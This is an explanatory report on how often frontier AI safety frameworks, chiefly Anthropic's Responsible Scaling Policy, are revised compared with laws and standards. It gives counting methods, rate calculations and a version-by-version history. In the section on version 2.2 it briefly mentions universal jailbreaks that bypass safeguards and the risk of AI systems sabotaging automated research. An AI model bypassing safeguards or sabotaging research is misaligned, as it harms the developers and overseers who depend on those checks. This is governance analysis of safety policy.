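# How Often Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Are Revised, Compared with Laws and Technical Standards

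## What is being compared, and why the rate of revision matters

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models, such as help with building biological weapons or carrying out large cyberattacks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024. The companies wrote these documents voluntarily and can revise them when they choose. Statutes, regulations and technical standards also set rules for dangerous technologies, but their authors can change them only through a fixed public or institutional procedure. Comparing how often these texts change helps show whether lawmakers who build on the companies' frameworks risk fixing in law rules that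 the companies still treat as drafts.

### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise, which Anthropic (2026) calls an "if-then" commitment. If a model exceeds a certain level of ability, for example in the biology needed to make a weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone who copies them run the model). That level is called a capability threshold. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) credits the general form to Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise the first such policies and later joined Anthropic. He argued that such commitments would let people prepare for catastrophic risks without first agreeing on whether those risks were close.

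OpenAI's first framework illustrates how the parts fit together. OpenAI (2023) chose four categories of risk to track: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. It defined grades for each category, from low to critical. A model would reach "high" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could find valuable flaws in well-defended systems and build working demonstrations of attacks on them without human help. The company would score each model before and after applying safeguards. It could release a model only if the score after safeguards was medium or lower, and continue developing it only if that score was high or lower. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, would advise the leadership and the board. OpenAI described its estimates of the risk levels as speculative and expected to refine them.

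By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, compared all twelve in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), with these results:

| Element | What the developer sets out | Frameworks that include it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protection of the weights against theft | 11 |
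| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access and on dangerous uses | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When the company will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When the company will stop building a model | 8 |
| Capability elicitation | Tests designed not to underestimate a model | 7 |
| Evaluation frequency | When, and how often, the company tests | 9 |
| Accountability | Internal or external oversight | 12 |
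| Update policy | An intention to revise the framework | 12 |

On METR's reading, the frameworks from Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA had no capability thresholds, the feature people most associate with these documents. Every framework included an intention to revise, but the procedures differed considerably. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the separate Long-Term Benefit Trust. Microsoft promised to discuss possible improvements every six months, with its Chief Responsible AI Officer reviewing any update. Naver promised only continuous updating. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, added a yearly external review, but its own executives approve the changes. None of the update clauses that METR quoted gives anyone outside the company a veto.

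### How the frameworks spread

Three companies had detailed frameworks when governments and developers met at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen companies each promised to publish one before the next summit, in France. Each was to name the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories also reserved the right to change their approaches as the science developed, provided that they told the public and gave their reasons. This was the first rule on revision that the companies shared, and it required them to explain changes but not to get anyone's approval.

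Four more companies signed later. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, showed in December 2025 that ten of the original sixteen had published a framework for severe risks, as had Magic and NVIDIA. Six signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for on-device AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), companies announced more than half of the frameworks during 2025, so most have a short revision history.

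### Codified instruments and who can change them

In this report, "codified instrument" means a statute, a regulation or a formal technical standard. All three go through a procedure that no single author controls.

A statute is a law that a legislature passes. To change it, a legislator introduces an amending bill, committees examine the bill, and in most systems two chambers must pass the same text. In the United States, the president or a state governor then signs or vetoes the bill. In the European Union, the Commission proposes an amendment, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both accept it. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act are statutes about frontier AI. The EU AI Act is formally called a "regulation", but the Parliament and the Council passed it as legislation, so it belongs with the statutes.

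A regulation, in the ordinary sense, is a rule that a government agency makes under a statute. A US federal agency normally publishes a proposed rule, invites and considers public comments, and then publishes a final rule with its reasons. It normally repeats these steps to amend the rule. The legislature does not need to vote, which saves time, but the agency must stay within the powers the statute gives it, and people affected by the rule can challenge it in court.

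Technical standards come from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards institutes. Experts nominated by those institutes draft or revise a text in committee. The national members then comment and vote, and a draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the members taking part in the committee's work. ISO 31000, a general guideline on risk management, is one such standard. Companies may ignore a standard unless a contract or a law requires it. A law may cite a specific edition of a standard, in which case a later edition has no legal effect until the law is updated.

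Codes of practice and official guidance fall between company policy and codified instruments. Independent experts drafted the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in a process run by the Commission's AI Office, and developers may choose to sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. A signatory cannot revise the code on its own. Guidance is easier to revise, since an agency can usually issue a new interpretation of a law on its own authority.

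### The dispute over early rules

The companies' frameworks have already shaped legislation. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund (2026) name SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws that drew on the frameworks. Some of the designers intended this. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) writes that one aim in 2023 was to test practices that could feed into regulation.

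Some commentators fear lock-in, in which an early rule stays in force after people know a better one because it has become too hard to change. A writer in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, considers premature regulation more damaging than continued study. In *A Moving Target* (2025), Anton Leicht doubts that governments are ready to regulate AI comprehensively. Both are writing about AI law in general, whereas the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal regime for relying on measurements and definitions that, in the institute's judgement, do not exist. There is no agreed method for evaluating loss of control, or even for measuring a model's ability to help with biological or cyber attacks, and the proposal attaches legal duties to "severe risk" without defining it. The institute also worries that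 Congress might displace state laws before the federal system can work.

An earlier critic, Simeon Campos, objected to the content of the frameworks. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), he compared these policies with ISO 31000 and found no thresholds for how likely a harm could be before it became unacceptable. He wanted every such policy to carry a notice that governments should not implement it as public policy.

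The usual answer to the fear of lock-in is that the frameworks are working drafts. Anthropic says it always planned the RSP as a "living document", and Karnofsky thought of the original as a "v1" that the company would keep improving. He asks readers to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad or harmless in itself. On this argument, nobody is stuck with the early thresholds if a company can replace them within months. Williams and Freund also welcome continued revision and warn the industry against settling too soon on one approach.

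Reputation can slow down a revision even where the formal procedure is light. Karnofsky pushed for the February 2026 rewrite of the RSP for about a year and wished it had come much faster. No legislature or regulator held it up. By his account, people inside and outside the company had come to see the policy as a hard commitment, and it was harder to change than he had expected.

Others, by contrast, take the same ease of revision as evidence that the frameworks never bound anyone. Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball argue along these lines in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* (2026), published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules. They write that within two years all three of the leading companies retreated from their safety promises or found ways round them, and that "no external standard stood in the way". A commenter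 in the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI developers, claimed in a remark that appears in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had been right to call the RSP empty. One reader replied by asking where he had said so beforehand.

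Much of the disagreement is about what kind of change people had reason to expect. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. One commenter had expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, and saw the removal of the if-then structure as a broken promise. Karnofsky replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk policy to change dramatically, and that he would never have agreed to limit later changes to details.

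The two sides are closer on the need for law than their tone suggests. Paul Christiano, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), supported the policies but denied that voluntary adoption could replace regulation. Karnofsky accepts that society cannot leave the matter to the companies. Karnofsky and ARI also agree that lawmakers have mostly required developers to have and publish a framework, and have not prescribed specific, ambitious safeguards. This limits the present danger of lock-in, because the format is entering law faster than the thresholds are.

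Binding rules can also allow for revision, even when they deliberately fix a minimum. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes a regulator that could raise safety standards but never lower them below a level already set, under a statute that would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

### Which questions a count can answer

A company may revise its framework often because it is learning quickly or because it drops promises as they become inconvenient. If it rarely revises the framework, the document may be working well, or nobody there may be consulting it. Counting revisions also gives equal weight to one that adds a safeguard and one that removes a commitment. Some revisions are scheduled. Google DeepMind promised to update its framework at least once a year, which would require an update even in a year when its staff learned little.

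Another problem with using the companies' record to dismiss the fear of lock-in is that the fear concerns the laws that borrow from a framework. However often Anthropic reissues the RSP, California's legislature must still amend SB 53 by its own procedure, and only the record of statutes can show how quickly legislatures amend laws.

Campos made a claim in 2023 that a count can partly test. He wrote that nobody had produced evidence of a framework improving substantially within a few years. Dated versions can show whether substantial changes have happened in that time; whether they were improvements is a matter for someone who reads the texts and the reasons that the companies gave. With that limit, the record can answer several questions:

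- How many times has each developer reissued its framework, and over how many years?
- How many of those reissues were rewrites, which change the structure or the main commitments, and how many were minor revisions to particular clauses?
- Do developers revise more often than legislatures, agencies and standards bodies amend texts of similar age and scope?
- Are the gaps between reissues growing or shrinking, and do reissues cluster around events such as the release of a stronger model or the start of a new legal duty?

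## Counting revisions and calculating a rate

To answer these questions, we need a list of dated versions of each document. We have to choose what to include in the list, and a single choice can raise the revision rate by half.

### Choosing the document

A developer may publish several documents about severe risk. Besides the RSP, Anthropic maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for improving its security and safeguards, and issues a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Anthropic says in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it addresses the specific requirements of laws such as California's SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, considers the compliance framework weaker than the RSP.

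The simplest rule is to count revisions to one document from its first version and count revisions to each companion document separately. For Anthropic, the main count covers the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which has a continuous history from September 2023.

The Roadmap shows why the counts should stay separate. Anthropic made twelve entries in the Roadmap's update log, on six dates between 2 April and 19 October 2026. Some entries record a completed goal, others move a deadline or add a goal, and one corrects a mistyped date. Anthropic also reissued the RSP on two of the six dates. Adding the other four to the RSP's eight reissues would raise the total to twelve, although Anthropic did not change the RSP's text on those four days.

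However, when the documents are counted separately, the main document's count misses changes made in its companion. For example, Anthropic can change a security deadline in the Roadmap without reissuing the RSP. The companion's count is therefore worth giving next to the main one.

Anthropic's Risk Reports do not count as revisions. Each one assesses the company's models as of a particular date, so a new report does not revise the previous one. Counting them would add two to four "revisions" a year just because Anthropic publishes them on a schedule. Outside reviews do not count either. For example, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comments on the company's assessment but does not change the RSP.

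A company can also make an important decision under its framework without revising it. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated, in a filing for its planned share offering, that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company was applying an existing rule, so the revision count stays the same.

### Listing and dating the versions

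The best starting point is the developer's own version list, checked against the document's changelog and saved copies. Anthropic promises in the RSP to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect and to record the differences in the changelog.

The date of the list also affects the count. The list on Anthropic's website on 29 April 2026 ended with version 3.2, and ten weeks later there were two more versions.

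Policy databases can mislead in another way, because many use categories designed for laws. In AGORA, a database of AI policies, the entry for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists one "proposed" date, 19 September 2023, and one "enacted" date, 15 October 2024. These are the effective dates of versions 1.0 and 2.0. Anthropic had already adopted version 1.0 when it published it, so "proposed" is wrong. A reader who took the entry for a full history would also count only one revision.

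The record should date each version by its effective date, the day the company starts to apply it. Board approval, the public announcement and the posting of the file may fall on other days. Anthropic prints the effective date on the cover of recent versions, such as 31 March 2025 on its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). If a developer gives no effective date, the record can use the publication date instead, as long as it notes the substitution.

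A count of revisions to a companion document should use the date the text changed. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October 2026 the company completed a goal on testing its own safeguards, and it removed the goal from the Roadmap on 19 October. The date of that revision is therefore 19 October.

### Separating rewrites, minor revisions and corrections

Every new numbered or dated version after the first counts as a reissue, however small the change, so a document with nine versions has been reissued eight times.

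The next step is to sort the reissues by content into rewrites, which change the structure or the main commitments, and minor revisions. If a developer corrects typing or formatting errors without issuing a new version, those corrections belong in a separate log.

A correction can look like a change of substance. On 29 July 2026 Anthropic changed a Roadmap deadline from 15 September to 30 September. This was a correction rather than a two-week extension, because the company had already set the later date in an entry of 5 May, and both dates were on the page before the edit.

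Version numbers and company labels help classify revisions but are not conclusive. Anthropic calls version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite" and version 2.2, which amended a footnote, a "minor revision". It announced version 3.0 as the third version of the policy, counting only whole-numbered versions. By that count, the rewrites are versions 2.0 and 3.0. The content of version 2.0 also supports classifying it as a rewrite, because it redefined the policy's safety levels and changed how the company would test for dangerous abilities.

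Version 2.1 is harder to classify. Anthropic described its changes as minor updates, but they added a capability threshold and dropped a promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. It counts here as a minor revision because the structure stayed the same. Someone who regarded that promise as one of the main commitments would count three rewrites instead of two, so anyone who publishes a count should also publish how they classified each revision.

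### The formulas

The calculation needs the effective date of every version and the date of the last check for new ones. From these we get four measures:

- **Revision rate:** the number of reissues divided by the years from the first version to the last check.
- **Mean interval:** the days from the first version to the latest reissue, divided by the number of reissues.
- **Median interval:** the middle value when the completed intervals are put in order of length. With an even number of intervals, it is the average of the middle two.
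- **Open interval:** the days from the latest reissue to the last check.

The same formulas work for rewrites alone. One year equals 365.25 days.

Calculating the rate only up to the latest reissue is a common mistake that makes the rate too high. It leaves out the time since then, when the company could have revised the document but did not. Suppose a company reissues a framework after 30 days and then leaves it unchanged for three years. The rate is about 0.3 a year over the whole period, but about 12 a year if the calculation stops at the reissue. This method also excludes any document that has never been revised, because there is no reissue at which to stop.

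### The Responsible Scaling Policy, worked in full

The dates below come from the changelog in version 3.4.

| Version | Effective date | Days since previous version | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | – | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 392 | Rewrite |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 167 | Minor revision |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | 44 | Minor revision |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | 286 | Rewrite |
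| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | 37 | Minor revision |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | 27 | Minor revision |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | 27 | Minor revision |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | 43 | Minor revision |

The eight intervals add up to 1,023 days, with a mean of 128 days and a median of 43.5. The mean is much higher because of a few long intervals, above all the first. Half of the intervals lasted 43 days or less. The first rewrite came 392 days after version 1.0, and the second came 497 days after the first.

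Searches on 4 December 2026 found no version later than 3.4. By then the open interval was 149 days, longer than all but three of the completed intervals. The whole period was 1,172 days, or 3.21 years. The table compares the rates at the two stopping points.

| Measure | Stopping at 8 July 2026 | Continuing to 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Period in years | 2.80 | 3.21 |
| All reissues per year | 2.9 | 2.5 |
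| Minor revisions per year | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Rewrites per year | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Ending the measurement period at the latest reissue therefore overstates the overall rate by about 15 per cent. The error can be larger for rewrites. Ending the period at the latest rewrite, in February 2026, gives 0.8 rewrites a year, which is about a third too high because it leaves out the 283 days from then to 4 December, when there were no further rewrites.

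The open interval is already longer than 44 days, so the median of the nine intervals will be 44 days no matter when it closes. The mean will be at least 130 days.

A web search can miss a version that a current official list would show. One missed reissue by 4 December would raise the rate from 2.5 to 2.8 a year. Another version may also follow. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, mentions that Anthropic was considering an update to the RSP to preserve human control over the development of its models. Updating the calculation means adding any new version to the list, moving the date of the last check and recalculating all four measures. If Anthropic issued nothing before 8 July 2027, a year after version 3.4, the rate would fall to 2.1.

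### How uncertain the rate is

If the list is complete, 2.5 reissues a year needs no margin of error as a description of the past. The figure is uncertain as an estimate of how often Anthropic tends to revise the policy, because with only eight reissues, small chance differences in timing could have produced six or eleven instead.

A standard rough method treats the reissues as a Poisson process, in which events happen independently and at a constant average rate. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average number of reissues over the period runs from 3.5, at which eight or more would have a 2.5 per cent chance, to 15.8, at which eight or fewer would have the same chance. This is equivalent to 1.1 to 4.9 reissues a year. For the two rewrites, the same method gives a range from below 0.1 to 2.3 a year, which is too wide to be of much use.

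The RSP does not fit the assumptions well because its reissues cluster. Anthropic made three in the 889 days before version 3.0 took effect, then five in the 135 days from 24 February to 8 July 2026, and none in the next 149 days. The reissues were not independent either. Anthropic issued version 3.1 partly because readers had found some of the wording in 3.0 unclear, and it revised one of the same definitions again in 3.4. When one reissue leads to another, eight reissues provide less information than eight independent ones would, so the interval is probably too narrow.

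Grouping reissues that follow within 60 days of the previous one can show the effect. This leaves three episodes of revision, beginning in October 2024, March 2025 and February 2026, for a rate of 0.9 a year (Poisson interval 0.2 to 2.7). The cut-off is arbitrary, and a 30-day limit would leave six episodes. The grouped figure is best used as a check on the main rate, particularly when comparing the RSP with a document whose author issues changes in batches.

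### Missed edits and false alarms

A version list contains only the changes that the developer chose to number or date. A company could replace a file and keep the same version number. Such a change can be detected by saving each file when it appears and comparing it with the file at the same address later. There seems to be no documented case of an entirely unannounced edit to the RSP, but Anthropic's website summaries omit some changes. For version 3.1, the website describes two wording changes, while the changelog inside the policy also lists a change to the use of internal feedback on Risk Reports. For version 2.1, the changelog records that Anthropic abandoned a promise about tests for the next safety level, but the website doesn't mention it. A count based on the website would still be right, but some revisions might be misclassified.

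Automatic page trackers tend to produce the opposite error. These services save copies of a web page at intervals and report any difference in the text. On 21 July 2026 ConductAtlas (2026) reported that OpenAI had updated its Frontier Governance Framework, a document about how the company's practices fit new legal requirements. The change was to the list of suggested articles under "Keep reading", where a post about long-horizon models had replaced one about teenagers as the first item. The tracker rated the change as low severity and described it as apparently editorial, but its headline statement was that OpenAI had updated the framework.

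On 9 September ConductAtlas recorded another update to the page. OpenAI had shortened the title and changed the related links, and the word "Loading…" had appeared. The page still showed its original date of 28 May.

Neither alert is evidence of a reissue, and counting both as reissues would give a rate of 3.8 a year by 4 December, higher than the RSP's. The tracker was comparing the eight sentences of a web page that links to the framework, so it could also miss a real revision if OpenAI replaced the linked document without changing the page. Even when a change is real, the tracker records the day it detected the difference, which can be later than the day of the change. The copies it compared for the July alert were three days apart. An alert is a reason to open the framework and compare its text and effective date with those of the last saved copy.

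## What Anthropic changed in each version of its policy

Anthropic has reissued its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP) eight times, with changes ranging from an amended footnote to the end of its unconditional commitment to pause. The changelog at the end of version 3.4 (2026) covers all eight reissues, usually with the company's reasons.

### Version 1.0: the baseline

Anthropic limited the first version of its policy to catastrophic risks. It defined these as devastation, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that an AI model directly caused and that would not have occurred without the model.

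The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, as it later explained, safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away. It promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

### Version 2.0: from fixed tests to an affirmative case

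In October 2024 Anthropic replaced many specific rules with general ones.

| Subject | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of an ASL | A class of models and the safeguards for them | A set of safeguards only |
| Evidence of safety | Results of prespecified tests | An affirmative case that the model is far enough from each capability threshold |
| Interval for reassessing improvements made after initial training | Three months | Six months |
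| Testing method | Fixed figures, such as 1 per cent of compute for drawing out a model's abilities | A general duty to match the effort that likely attackers would make |
| Ability to copy itself and adapt without human help | Triggers stricter safeguards automatically | Prompts further testing and faster preparation |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Specific technical and operational measures | Standards to meet, with more freedom over the measures |

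An affirmative case is an argument, from all the available evidence, that a model remains safely below a threshold. Anthropic said it preferred this approach because tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or raise the alarm too early, and because the best tests changed so often that getting board approval beforehand was impractical. The new rule requires the company to show that a model is below the threshold, but it also gives the company's staff more say over what evidence is sufficient.

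Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* disagreed at the time about how much Anthropic had given up. One objected that employees would now design tests as they went along, and that the chief executive, who has a strong incentive to release models, would make the decision. Another replied that the old policy had neither fully specified any test nor suggested that Anthropic would design its tests before training a model. In this second commenter's reading, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would only approve or reject a report arguing that a model was below the threshold.

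Anthropic also reviewed its own compliance with version 1.0. Anthropic admitted four lapses:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of model autonomy without first amending the policy, which arguably required an amendment.
- Some evaluations left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as prompting it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.
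- In one area of risk, it had not designed the tests to show that a model was below the danger level by the required margin, a sixfold increase in scale.

The company judged that all four posed minimal risk. For the incomplete techniques, it began tracking the gaps systematically, and in the other three cases it changed or clarified the rule. It extended the testing interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter cycle had pushed teams to test often at the expense of thoroughness. That is a plausible lesson from a year's practice. The change also means that evaluations finished three days after the three-month mark would no longer breach the policy.

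Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, reports assessing each model's capabilities and safeguards, and outside expert input on those assessments. It removed other commitments, including one under ASL-2 to protect against distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its outputs. Anthropic said it dropped this commitment because models at that level had not yet reached dangerous capabilities.

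### Version 2.1: new thresholds and a dropped promise

Five months later, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also split the AI research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the scaling of AI systems.

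In the same version, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define the next level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous capabilities do not emerge in distinct groups, so preparing tests one level at a time added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stricter safeguards.

The old promise gave outsiders more to check, because it required Anthropic to produce a set of tests by a certain stage of development, while the new one allowed it to reconsider the list and leave it unchanged. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards about two months after the change, when the old promise would have required it to have tests for ASL-4. However, the new thresholds partly served the same purpose, because they identified capabilities that would require safeguards beyond ASL-3.

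### Version 2.2: a narrower security standard

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the range of attackers that Anthropic had to defend against under the ASL-3 security standard. Previously, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones whom a state had compromised. Version 2.2 removed all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders from its scope, so Anthropic no longer had to defend the model weights against, for example, a highly skilled employee acting alone.

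Anthropic based the exclusion on how it expected harm to happen. For weapons, its main concern was large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique for bypassing safeguards on many kinds of request, was more likely to lead to this than theft of the weights. It also thought the few employees who might be capable of such a theft added little to the overall risk. For automated AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

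Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time later that month, at most 17 days after the exclusion took effect. It may have finished analyzing the threats just as it needed the result, or it may have reduced the requirement to one it could meet in time. The reasons in the changelog concern the threats and do not explain the timing, so they are consistent with both explanations.

In 2026, Anthropic's policy again covered insiders, this time at a higher level of capability. Anthropic now recommends that once AI can automate research, all developers in the industry should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access, including chief executives, could not use their models to cause a catastrophe.

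### Version 3.0: company plans and industry recommendations

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. This was the central rule until February 2026, when Anthropic replaced it and much of the structure around it.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
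|---|---|---|
| Training or releasing a dangerous model | Only with adequate safeguards | Anthropic must delay only in certain circumstances, which depend on its competitors |
| Safeguards for future models | Anthropic's own obligation at each threshold | Company plans, with more demanding recommendations for the whole industry |
| Planned improvements | No required roadmap | A public Frontier Safety Roadmap |
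| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months |

Anthropic's plans for itself are measures it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do. Its recommendations describe what it believes would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer followed them. At the threshold for novel biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more uses, while it recommends that developers show that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to bypass the safeguards or steal the model's weights. Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

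An appendix contains what remains of the commitment to delay:

- **If Anthropic is ahead:** It will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This applies if it has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. The obligation ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **If its competitors are careful:** It will delay until its safeguards match theirs. This applies if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument for safety.
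- **If a competitor has a better safeguard:** It will make a significant effort to match the safeguard if the cost is similar, but will not necessarily delay.

A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research and development. Crossing the biological weapons threshold alone would therefore not trigger either commitment to delay.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. This fairly describes the main change, but it leaves out the case in which all the competitors are careful and Anthropic must delay to match them.

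The Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic promises to grade its progress against, though the company says they are "not hard commitments". It may change them but will try not to lower a goal just because it has failed to reach it. In the Risk Reports, Anthropic must describe the threats, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If that argument depends heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust as well as the executives.

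### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the response

Anthropic thought that the original policy had partly worked. Its staff had built better filters for dangerous content because they needed to meet ASL-3, and the safeguards had proved affordable. Anthropic gave three reasons for changing the policy's structure before reaching the higher levels.

Anthropic's first reason for the rewrite was that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models appear before such studies are finished. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for AI research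 but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder.

The other two reasons were that governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at the highest levels. On the second point, Anthropic cited a report on protecting model weights in which the research organisation RAND judged that its top security standard was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

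These changes rest on an argument about competition. If careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in detail against the rewrite. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he thanked the company for admitting in advance that it would not keep its old commitments, but he still considered them broken promises because people had relied on them when making important decisions. He expected the change to make it harder to trust Anthropic, and harder for AI companies and governments to coordinate. In his second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he found little in the new text that was likely to constrain the company.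 Much depends on whether there is a "strong argument" for safety, and Anthropic's executives usually judge that themselves. He also pointed out that if the industry recommendations describe what safety requires, a company that does less is, by its own account, not doing enough.

Defenders of the rewrite question whether the old commitment was as firm as it looked. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text had always warned that the company might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Williams and Freund think it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that a company will not follow. They also worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

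At least one critic had pointed out the weakness well before the rewrite. In a LessWrong discussion of the original policy and the trust, under a post listed as Anthropic's, a commenter wrote that the policy did not strictly require a pause and that the company's presentation of it had misled people in practice. OpenAI's framework was still a beta version at the time.

Karnofsky's defence shows that readers had some warning, but the change was not small. Under version 2.2, training a dangerous model without adequate safeguards would have broken a clear rule that anyone could cite. Under version 3.0, the same decision could comply with the policy if Anthropic published its reasoning and neither commitment to delay applied.

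### Versions 3.1 to 3.4: repairs to the new structure

Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI R&D in versions 2.1 and 3.0, and again in two of the four versions that followed.

| Version | When a model, or the company's progress, reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.0 | A model can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | Two levels: a model can fully automate entry-level research, or dramatically accelerate scaling |
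| 3.0 | AI compresses two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one |
| 3.1 | The same idea, with the doubling explicitly in AI capabilities rather than in researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | A doubling that shows in the actual pace of progress; a steady or slowing pace does not count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The unclear wording that Anthropic corrected in version 3.1 could refer either to faster progress or to more productive researchers, and estimates of the two differ widely. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model in autumn 2026 estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found that the models' benchmark scores were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. If the threshold referred to productivity and the employees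 were even roughly right, Anthropic would have passed it easily.

Under version 3.4 there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models.
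2. It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power.
3. Continuing the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, a company normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, which increases effective scale ninefold. Two such years would increase it 81-fold (9 × 9). The rate of progress doubles if the company achieves that gain in one year.

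Version 3.4 settled another ambiguity, which was whether the threshold is met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors, such as harder problems, slow it down by as much, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because it wants the threshold to mark the start of a process in which AI improvements feed further improvements. It admitted that such a process had "proven difficult to operationalize". The revision took effect on 8 July, a week before the cutoff date for the model assessments in the August Risk Report.

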